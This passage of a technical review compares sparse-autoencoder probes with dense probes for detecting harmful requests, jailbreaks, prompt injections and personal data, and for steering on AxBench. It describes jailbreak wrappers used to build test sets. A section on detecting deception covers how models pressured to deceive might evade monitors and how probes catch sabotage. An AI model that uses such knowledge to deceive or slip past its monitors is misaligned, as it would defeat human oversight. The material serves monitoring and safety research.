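$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \lambda\,\lVert z \rVert_0 + \beta\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(w^\top z + b),\, y\big)$$

where $z$ is the list of latent activations, $y$ the label and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. The first two terms are the usual ones for reconstruction and sparsity. The third is the error of a probe on the latents, so the latents shift toward whatever separates the labelled classes. This should narrow the difference between a sparse and a dense probe on the concept in question, but it needs the labels before the SAE is finished. Someone who has them can already train a dense probe, and would need another reason, such as wanting a classifier that people can read, to do the extra work.

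## Detecting harmful requests phrased in new ways

People can reword a harmful request until a chat model's filter misses it, so a detector has to work on phrasings that were not in its training data. Researchers hoped SAEs would help with this. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea and published the results in March 2025. They studied only one concept, harmful intent, but their shifted test set was much larger than any that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

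They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few ideas, such as danger and violence, plus some typical signs of a user trying to get around a model's safety training. An SAE should have a latent, or a small group of latents, for each of these. A sparse probe would have to rely on these latents, so they expected it to beat a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, even if it did slightly worse on familiar ones.

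### How the team built the shifted prompts

A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. Harmful requests were still labeled harmful when a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution set instead used AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), an internal set of chat data, and a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

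The team then made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, mostly role-play instructions, to some of the harmful prompts so that they looked less like plain harmful requests. It also wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words in the text. A detector that only reacts to alarming words would wrongly flag these.

| Set | Prompts | Sources | Jailbreak styles | Harmless rewrites |
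|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,046 | HarmBench, Alpaca | four | two |
| Validation | 1,014 | HarmBench, Alpaca | the same four | the same two |
| OOD | 3,850 | AdvBench, over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data | two others | two others |

Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones, which made the shift larger. Before training any probe, it removed some formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca that it had found by inspecting SAE latents. This cleaning also helped the dense probe, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution.

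All the probes read the residual stream of the instruction-tuned model Gemma 2 9B IT at layer 20, where the results were most reliable. Smith and colleagues compared reading a fixed token near the end of the prompt with taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. The maximum was generally best, but reading only the token that closes the user's turn was about as good. They suspect that the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that token, which would explain why taking the maximum helped them less than it had helped Bricken and colleagues.

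### Dense probe against latents

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts.

Single latents were clearly worse and could not fit the training set. Probes with 2 to 50 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

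According to the post's summary, a sparse probe can fit the training set with about 20 latents. According to the detailed text, 5 or more latents close most of the gap to the dense probe, although a small gap generally remains. These statements are compatible if the score rises steeply up to about 5 latents and slowly after that. The sparse probe does not generalise as well as the dense one with either number of latents. The limit on $k$ was not the only reason for worse performance, since a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse on the OOD prompts than one on the original activations.

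### Training the SAE on conversations

Smith and colleagues worried that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they might lack latents for things that happen mostly in chats. Google DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on that model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, not real conversations.

The team tried both training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. The two methods improved the probes by similar amounts, so the team used fine-tuning, which takes less compute, for the main results. The gain was largest for SAEs with a low L0, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. Overall, chat data closed only about half of the gap.

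Smith and colleagues tried several variations on the fine-tuning, and none made a measurable difference. They started from SAEs for the base model and for the chat model, and they stopped the original training early to keep the total number of steps the same. They also reset some latents to random values, on the theory that the existing latents were "already taken" and could not adapt to new features. Finally, they added the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. This last variation is the most informative, because an SAE that lacked only examples of harmful requests should have improved once it got them. They caution that their setup may have been too noisy to detect small differences, which a larger probing dataset might reveal.

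*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, describes a much larger SAE, with 512,000 latents and 64 active latents per token. They trained it on GPT-4o activations from 136 billion tokens of pretraining data and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. They probed for harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, for false answers to factual questions, and for the sentiment of film reviews.

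The SAE probes used about 1,000 latents, max-pooled over the passage, and with plenty of training data they generally beat a probe on the last token's raw activations. They did not beat it on sentiment when labels were scarce, probably because the last token already holds most of the signal there. On harassment, with the largest training set, ten latents were enough to be competitive. But the raw probe read only one token, and the paper has no attention probe to compare with the SAE probes. Max-pooling the raw activations made results worse, so it could not stand in for an attention probe. The paper also mentions anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat all of these methods.

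The tests also covered shifts from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations, separately for harassment and violence. In two of these four cases, both involving a change of language, the SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. This fits the failure of the "living room" latent to respond to French.

When compute at run time allows, they recommend appending a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a linear probe on the activations that follow, without an SAE. This prompted probe needed the fewest labels and generalised at least as well as the ordinary probe in all four cases. Adding an SAE did not improve it substantially.

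### A baseline with no room above it

The dense probe scored 0.999 on the harmful-intent test, so even a perfect detector would have improved the score by only about 0.001, which is smaller than the noise in most such experiments. This made it nearly impossible for the test to show that SAEs can beat dense probes on shifted data.

The test is more informative than the dense probe's near-maximum score suggests, because SAE probes could still fail it. By the criteria Smith and colleagues had set, an SAE probe with an OOD score of 0.998 would probably have counted as a success. The ceiling does not explain why the sparse probes lost accuracy on the new jailbreaks when the dense probe did not. However, because of the ceiling, the test cannot show whether SAE latents would help once the dense probe begins to fail.

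Detecting harmful requests is harder when harmless ones also sound dangerous. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained dense probes for four base models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. He tested them on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts sound harmful. Their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

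Google DeepMind's OOD set also contained prompts that sound harmful, and its dense probe classified them well. Tsatsos may have gotten a different result because he used about a ninth as much training data, fed the models raw text without the chat format, or took his harmful prompts from different sources. Whether the model had learned to refuse requests probably matters less, because AUROC on OR-Bench rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 when Tsatsos applied the same probes to instruction-tuned versions of his models.

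Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that simple word counts did as well. Running a word-based classifier next to the probe is an easy way to check whether word counts alone can identify the malicious prompts in a test set, and it would have helped in judging the 0.999 result.

A better test for SAEs is one on which the dense probe clearly performs poorly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a paper from the security company Zenity, built one from 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in emails or other data that an AI agent processes. Ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset into training and test parts, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset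 a prompt came from. This is a serious problem here because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Fomin instead left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out.

On activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a dense probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on held-out datasets. That drop left plenty of room for the SAE probe to do better, but it had only 0.838 on the held-out datasets. The SAE probe could weight all 131,072 latents, so its lower score was not due to being limited to a few. The dense probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because a dense probe had slightly higher overall accuracy at layer 27 than at layer 31.

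Fomin's analysis of the latents also bears on the original hypothesis. For each latent $j$ he compared its weight $w_j$ in a probe trained on all the data with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was missing, and took the worst case:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

As an invented example, suppose a latent for email formatting has a weight of −2.0 when the training data includes a collection of harmless office emails and −0.1 when it does not. Its $r_j$ is at most 0.05, so the latent helped to recognise the email collection but is little help in detecting attacks in general. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most heavily weighted latents were such shortcuts. A classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time from latents and 89% of the time from raw activations. The latents therefore made incidental differences between datasets easier to find, although the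 hope had been that a probe on latents would ignore them.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that Fomin tested whether these shortcuts caused the loss and found that they did not cause the drop on new datasets.

One objection to Smith and colleagues' result is that they tested only one concept, one model and one team's SAEs. Fomin's result and the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues partly address this objection, because simple baselines also won on another model, against SAEs from another developer and on many kinds of attack.

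These results don't show that a dense probe generalises well to every shift, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. If a model had no more concepts than dimensions and its activations lost no information about them, a linear classifier could predict from the activations any label that it could predict from the strengths of the concepts. This is no longer guaranteed under superposition, when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

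A new jailbreak can be a new combination of familiar parts. The paper's experiments tested new combinations of concepts using training data that paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A linear probe fit the training data well but failed on the missing pair. SAEs also failed. Sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input instead of using a trained encoder, recovered the concepts.

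Another objection, from a reader of the post by Smith and colleagues, is that the labels reflect a human concept of harm, and the model's concept may differ slightly. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would still make errors on the human labels, while a dense probe is trained directly on them. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would be a fairer test of whether latents describe the model. But someone who has to block harmful requests needs the human definition, so the objection is not a reason to choose the SAE for that job.

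### Detecting deception

Unlike harmful intent, which is a property of the user's text, deception is a property of the model's own behaviour, and it is closer to the long-term goals for which many researchers developed SAEs. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, built both linear and SAE probes for deception in 2025. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes again did better. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports that Apollo's probes also often outperformed detectors that see only the model's text, including when Apollo asked the model a follow-up question and probed its activations on that question.

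The same paper notes that Apollo did not test models under strong pressure to deceive their monitor, so good results so far do not show that probes would work on such models. A monitoring prompt might even act as a signal for the model to cooperate with the deception. A probe avoids that risk because it adds no text to the conversation, an advantage that SAE and dense probes share.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) supports using probes to detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model does not put into words. Its probes did not need the model's written reasoning, and they outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. SAEs therefore have a stronger baseline to beat on deception than they did in Apollo's comparison, though false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

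### SAE probes in use at Rakuten

The clearest counter-example is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a detector that finds personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, employs most of the post's authors, and presents the project as a customer story to advertise its product Ember. The production messages come from real users and contain personal data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

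For privacy reasons, the team could train only on synthetic messages written by language models, but had to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in real messages. This distribution shift came from the privacy constraint, not from the experiment's design. The probes classified every token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running beside Rakuten's main one. Goodfire trained its own SAE, with 32,768 latents, on English and Japanese text.

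On real data, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data (higher recall) than probes on raw activations or even extensively tuned attention probes. They also did better when some labels were wrong. They had no advantage on English messages alone when the test data was the same kind as the training data.

The choice of classifier makes the result harder to compare with the others. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and used the best one for each kind of input, which was a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both are built from decision trees, in which each split uses one input. That suits latents better than the entries of the residual stream. The attention probes do not have this problem and also lost, so a weak baseline is probably not the whole explanation.

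Goodfire's test also included a stronger baseline, DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than Llama. After fine-tuning on the task, it matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat them when covering half of those tokens was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still worth using because one can add a probe for a new kind of data without retraining a whole model or running another one. That is a reasonable argument, but it applies to dense probes as well.

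The cost figures show no advantage for SAEs over dense probes either. Goodfire reports that its probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting a large language model of comparable accuracy for the same task. The probe's F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama 3.1 8B itself. Goodfire acknowledges that the saving comes from using a small model and applies to both kinds of probe. The SAE's encoder multiplies 4,096 activations by 32,768 rows of weights, which takes about 134 million multiplications per token, while a linear probe needs 4,096. The encoder still adds less than 2% to the roughly 8 billion multiplications that Llama needs for the same token.

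Goodfire offers several explanations for why its result differs from earlier ones:

- The shift from synthetic to real data may be larger than the shifts in other studies.
- Its SAE was only 8 times as wide as the activation vector, against 32 times in most earlier work, and a narrower SAE may split concepts into fewer pieces.
- It classified single tokens, while Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole prompts.
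- Much of its data was in Japanese, a language that Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

Fomin's result is evidence against the size of the shift as the explanation, since the SAE still lost when whole datasets were new to his probes. Width is also a doubtful explanation, because it hardly mattered in the search by Kantamneni and colleagues, although they classified whole prompts in English. The task and the language are more plausible explanations. A name or phone number takes up a few tokens with a recognisable form, and one latent may represent it well, but a single latent is less likely to capture harmful intent. Training linear, attention and SAE probes on a public multilingual dataset of synthetic personal data, then testing them on real text from a different source, could settle the question.

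### What a monitor needs in practice

Google has since deployed activation probes in Gemini, its main commercial model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this work. Four of its authors also took part in the harmful-intent experiment, but none of the detectors the paper compares uses an SAE. The team trained on short prompts and tested on several distribution shifts, including multi-turn conversations and prompts that surrounded the attack with an average of more than 900,000 tokens of code.

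| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Newly generated disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 70.48% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 2.40% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| The probe that the team selected | 0.7% | 2.41% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.74% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

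The linear probe misses 70% of known jailbreaks here, although a similar simple probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks in the harmful-intent test. Unlike AUROC, the miss rate depends on a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose one that gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The task is also harder, since requests for help with an attack look very similar to legitimate security work. They consider all of their detectors to be "far from saturating the task", so an SAE would have room to improve on the probe, which it did not have in the harmful-intent test.

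How a probe combines token scores matters a lot on long prompts. An averaging probe misses a short attack because the other tokens dominate the average. If 50 tokens score +10 and the remaining 899,950 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average over each 10-token window and uses the highest one. It handled long prompts after training only on short ones, whereas training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

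Max-pooling is the most successful way to read a whole prompt with SAEs, but the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens. If a latent has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of firing by mistake on each token, the probability that it fires at least once in a prompt of 900,000 tokens is about 0.9999. Some of the Gemini probes that used a maximum had this problem, and one flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Nobody has published a comparison of max-pooled latents on prompts of this length, so a team that wants to use them should first measure false alarms on such prompts.

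A high AUROC is also weaker evidence than it appears that a monitor works. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites one case in which an AUROC of 0.998 did not mean that the probe identified malicious content, and another in which acting on the outputs of a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent less successful at its task.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides when its score is clearly high or low and passes the uncertain cases to the language model. Passing on about 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. A better detector would help such a system mainly by resolving the uncertain cases or reducing their number. An SAE probe with a worse overall AUROC than the dense probe could still do that if the two made mistakes on different prompts, but the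 team would have to test the combination to find out.

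## Steering a model's answers on AxBench

If adding a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations makes the model write about the latent's concept, people could use SAEs to adjust the model's behaviour. Early work had some success with this, but no benchmark compared it with other ways of controlling a model on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to make that comparison. It tests both concept detection and steering, and the SAEs did badly on both.

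### From a latent's description to a dataset

AxBench takes its concepts from the SAEs themselves. Each concept is the auto-interpretation description of one Gemma Scope latent, as published on Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues worked at four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both in their instruction-tuned versions. They drew 500 concepts for each site. The data for a concept then come mostly from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that sees only the description:

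1. GPT-4o-mini assigns the concept to a genre (text, code or mathematics), and the pipeline draws instructions of that genre from public collections.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers 72 of the instructions and works the concept into each answer. These are the positive examples.
3. The Gemma model that is to be steered answers 72 instructions from all genres without being told about any concept. These are the negative examples, and all concepts share them to save money.
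4. For the detection test only, GPT-4o-mini writes the hard negatives, after listing words related to the concept and keeping those with several meanings.

For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money. A detector that has learned only the word "bank" would wrongly flag it. The whole procedure costs less than one cent per concept, according to Wu and colleagues' code repository.

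GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a method trained on these labels can learn some of the difference between the two models' writing along with the concept. The hard negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini, make that shortcut less useful in the detection test, but the difference remains in the training data.

### The methods

Prompting needs no training. For steering, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request. For detection, the language model that judges the steering test rates how strongly the concept is present in a text.

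Three methods train the model on the positive examples until it writes such answers by itself. Full supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts all of its weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W \leftarrow W + UV$$

LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning, leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations:

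$$x \leftarrow x + R^\top(Mx + b - Rx)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few directions, $Rx$ is the activation's current position along them, and $Mx + b$ is the position the edit moves it to. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The new position depends on $x$, so LoReFT can edit different tokens' activations differently.

The remaining methods look for one direction $w$ per concept. They detect the concept by how far an activation extends along the direction, and they steer by addition. They differ in how they find $w$:

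- Difference-in-means takes its two averages over all the tokens of the positive and negative examples.
- The linear probe classifies single tokens by whether they come from a positive or a negative example.
- The supervised steering vector (SSV) trains $w$ so that adding it to every token's activation makes the positive answers as likely as possible.
- ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, trains one direction to detect and steer at the same time.
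- The SAE supplies a latent that already exists and learns nothing from the examples.

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, so it deserves a closer look. For a text with token activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it first computes a detection score for each token, much as an SAE's encoder would:

$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t \cdot w)$$

It then averages the $k$ largest of these scores and shifts every token along $w$ by that amount:

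$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j\Big)\,w$$

Training minimises the model's prediction loss on the positive answers with this shift in place, plus a penalty on the scores outside the top $k$:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |a_j|$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $k = 2$ and the scores on four tokens are 0, 3, 5 and 1. The top two average 4, so every token moves by $4w$. The other two sum to 1, so the penalty is $\lambda \cdot 1$. The first term rewards a direction that produces the concept when added. The penalty pushes the scores toward zero on most tokens, so that a high score marks where the concept occurs. This gives ReFT-r1 some of the sparsity of an SAE latent, but someone has to name the concept first.

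### Detection results

Wu and colleagues compared the detectors by AUROC. They describe a detector's score for a text as the maximum over the text's tokens in one place and the mean in another, so anyone repeating the test should check the code. They also included a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words. SAE-A is their name for the SAE when its latent is chosen using the labelled examples instead of by description.

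| Method | Average AUROC | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
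| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

The SAE's average AUROC of 0.695 is poor for a latent whose description defined the task. A detector that only fires or stays silent would get that AUROC if its hit rate were 39 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Choosing the latent with labels raises the average to 0.917, which closes about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. Most of the SAE's shortfall in this test therefore came from poor matches between descriptions and latents, since the dictionary usually contained a latent that separated the texts fairly well.

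A bag-of-words classifier, which doesn't model meaning, comes within 0.03 of the best method even with hard negatives included, so most of the test texts can be recognised by their vocabulary. The differences among the leading methods are also small. The test can identify bad detectors, such as the SAE with its default descriptions, but it is less useful for ranking good ones. The repository has a harder version with 100 negatives for each positive, which is closer to the conditions of a deployed detector.

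### How the judge scores a steered answer

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues gave the model instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of everyday requests, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. The judge gives three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score is for whether the answer includes the concept.
- The instruction score is for whether the answer relates to what the user asked.
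- The fluency score is for whether the text reads as natural language.

The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_{concept}} + \frac{1}{s_{instruction}} + \frac{1}{s_{fluency}}}$$

Suppose the concept is lighthouses and the user asks how to remove a coffee stain. One answer is fluent and full of lighthouses but gives only half of the advice. It scores 2 for the concept, 1 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The ordinary average would be 1.67, but the harmonic mean gives more weight to the low score. Another answer explains stain removal perfectly and never mentions a lighthouse. It scores 0, 2 and 2, and its overall score is 0 because a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. With the ordinary average, it would score 1.33, so a steering method could get that score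 without changing the model's answer at all.

An answer scores 0 if it fails on any of the three counts, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The share of a method's answers that score above zero therefore lies between $\bar{s}/2$ and $\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is its average score. An average of 0.2 means that between 10% and 20% of the answers passed on all three counts.

Methods that add a direction also need a strength. Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions for each concept, five for choosing the steering factor and five for scoring it. An invented case shows why the split is necessary. At the best factor, the first five answers get 1.2, 0, 1.5, 0 and 0, an average of 0.54. At the same factor, the other five get 0, 0, 1.5, 0 and 0, an average of 0.3. The factor won partly because it was lucky on the first half, and 0.3 is the honest estimate. (Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using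 one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept.)

AxBench chooses a steering strength using only five instructions, which hurts weak methods most. If each answer at a given strength has a 12% chance of scoring above zero, independently of the others, all five will score zero about 53% of the time. A useful strength can therefore easily look as bad as a useless one. A practitioner who tuned on more instructions would probably get somewhat better steering from an SAE than AxBench did.

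### Steering results

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | not reported | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
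| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

At most 16.5% of the answers steered with the SAE scored above zero, so at least 83% failed completely. Prompting succeeded on at least 45%, and on at least 53% with the larger model. A method's score at one site averages 2,500 answers (500 concepts with five scored instructions each), so chance does not explain a gap of this size.

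The paper's title claims that "even simple baselines" beat SAEs. For steering, this is clearly true of prompting, but the evidence is weaker for difference-in-means. Its average is 0.074 higher than the SAE's, and the two are almost equal at layer 31 of the 9B model. Compared concept by concept, difference-in-means beat the SAE 58.7% of the time and ReFT-r1 beat it 81.8% of the time. These figures are from the results table; the running text gives 61.6% and 88.0%. The linear probe, which was nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE, as did the supervised steering vector.

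A good detector can be a poor steering direction. Suppose one entry of the activation is $c + n$ and another is $n$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is something unrelated. The best classifier subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel $n$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first entry, so its direction is $(1, 0)$. Steering with the classifier's weights also lowers the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept, and stronger steering does more damage. Difference-in-means finds $(1, 0)$ if $n$ has the same average in both classes. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a similar argument from brain imaging for using decoder directions rather than encoder weights.

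ReFT-r1 is the most informative comparison because, like the SAE, it steers at test time by adding a multiple of a single fixed direction to the activations. Its average score is more than three times the SAE's. The SAE's low score must therefore come from its direction, the scaling, or both, rather than from a general limit on steering with one direction.

Later work has improved this form of steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces RePS, which trains a direction to make the steered answer more likely than the ordinary one when the steering factor is positive, and to remove the concept when it is negative. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also lists steering results, RePS averages 0.720 and beats prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, 0.756 to 0.698. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which also trained vectors for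 the 500 concepts, confirms that the training objective has a large effect on the score.

The leaderboard's top entry is *HyperSteer* (2025), which uses a second network to produce the steering vector for a concept. It averages 0.917, but only at layer 20 of each model. Prompting averages 0.903 at that layer and 0.894 across all layers tested. The leaderboard labels its steering column "win rate", but the numbers are overall scores. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also reports beating prompting at layer 20 of both models, by getting more of the concept into the answers. On the 2B model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

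### Whether the comparison was fair to SAEs

The most common complaint is that the SAE had to rely on an automatic description while its rivals learned from 144 labelled examples. SAE-A partly addresses this by using the same examples to choose its latent. Labels raised the detection score by 0.222 and lowered the steering score by 0.008. The lack of labels therefore explains much of the detection result, but using labels this way does not improve steering. Choosing latents another way might, since SAE-A selects a latent for firing on the right texts rather than for its decoder direction's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) and Jørgensen and Hansen both report much higher scores with latents chosen differently.

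The choice of concepts, however, favors SAEs. AxBench includes only concepts that an SAE latent supposedly represents. A user who wants a model to avoid, say, giving legal advice in a particular jurisdiction has no guarantee that an SAE has a latent for that.

How generous AxBench is to SAEs depends on whether the latents' descriptions are right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent described as responding to living rooms that in fact responded to the English phrase. In a case like that, AxBench trains the rival methods on the described concept and gives the SAE a lower score because its latent responds to something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions may have lowered the SAE's scores. A defender of SAEs can reasonably say that the test partly measures auto-interpretation. But someone who looks up a latent on Neuronpedia and steers with it has the same problem,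 so the result fairly describes that practice, even if it doesn't fairly describe what the SAE has learned.

Odd descriptions can lower other methods' scores too. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with short topic tags that people had given to Stack Exchange posts, prompting improved as well, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. The absolute scores in AxBench are therefore a poor guide to how well any method would steer toward a concept that a person has stated plainly.

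Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The results are consistent with this, since the average score for prompting rises from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE's stays at about 0.16. But someone who needs a model to talk about a concept has no reason to care where the ability comes from, and prompting is available to everyone and nearly free. The objection is stronger when the goal is to learn what a direction inside the model does, since prompting doesn't reveal that. Even then, it doesn't excuse the SAE's low score, because ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means also steer through the activations, without a prompt about the concept, and both scored higher than the SAE.

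GPT-4o-mini's role in almost every step may also have biased the results. It wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts, then judged whether the answers contained the concept. Methods that used its examples or instructions may have been fitted to its criteria for "including" a concept, an advantage the SAE did not have. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and using a judge from another developer would be an easy way to test it.

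Wu and colleagues checked the judge against people. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which reuses the judge's prompts, five participants each scored 30 answers from six methods at layer 20 of the 9B model. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one human and another. This is good evidence that the judge is no worse than a person, but it also suggests that people do not agree much on single answers, since a correlation of 0.57 means that one rater's scores account for only about a third of the variation in another's.

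Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of this noise but not consistent errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that got a concept score of 0, and therefore an overall score of 0, even though they were on the topic or very close to it. If such mistakes affect every method equally often, they lower all the scores in proportion and don't change the ranking. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people are somewhat more lenient than GPT-4o-mini, but gave no clear evidence of a bias toward particular methods.

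Wu and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which has SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model but, for the 2B model, only SAEs trained on the base version. At two of the four sites, those in the 2B model, the latents therefore came from a slightly different model than the one being steered. This probably made little difference, because the 9B SAEs, which did match their model, steered no better than the 2B ones and were worse at detecting concepts.

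Even a supervised method that beats SAEs on every concept needs a list of concepts. To show that supervised dictionaries can be as large as an SAE's, Wu and colleagues trained difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 concepts at a time. They also made a ReFT-r1 dictionary for layer 20 of the 9B model browsable on Neuronpedia. At less than a cent per concept, the training data for a dictionary of that size cost under $160. But the concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. AxBench does not score SAEs for supplying that list, and it was not designed to test whether a list from another source, such as one that a language model writes on request, would have worked as well.

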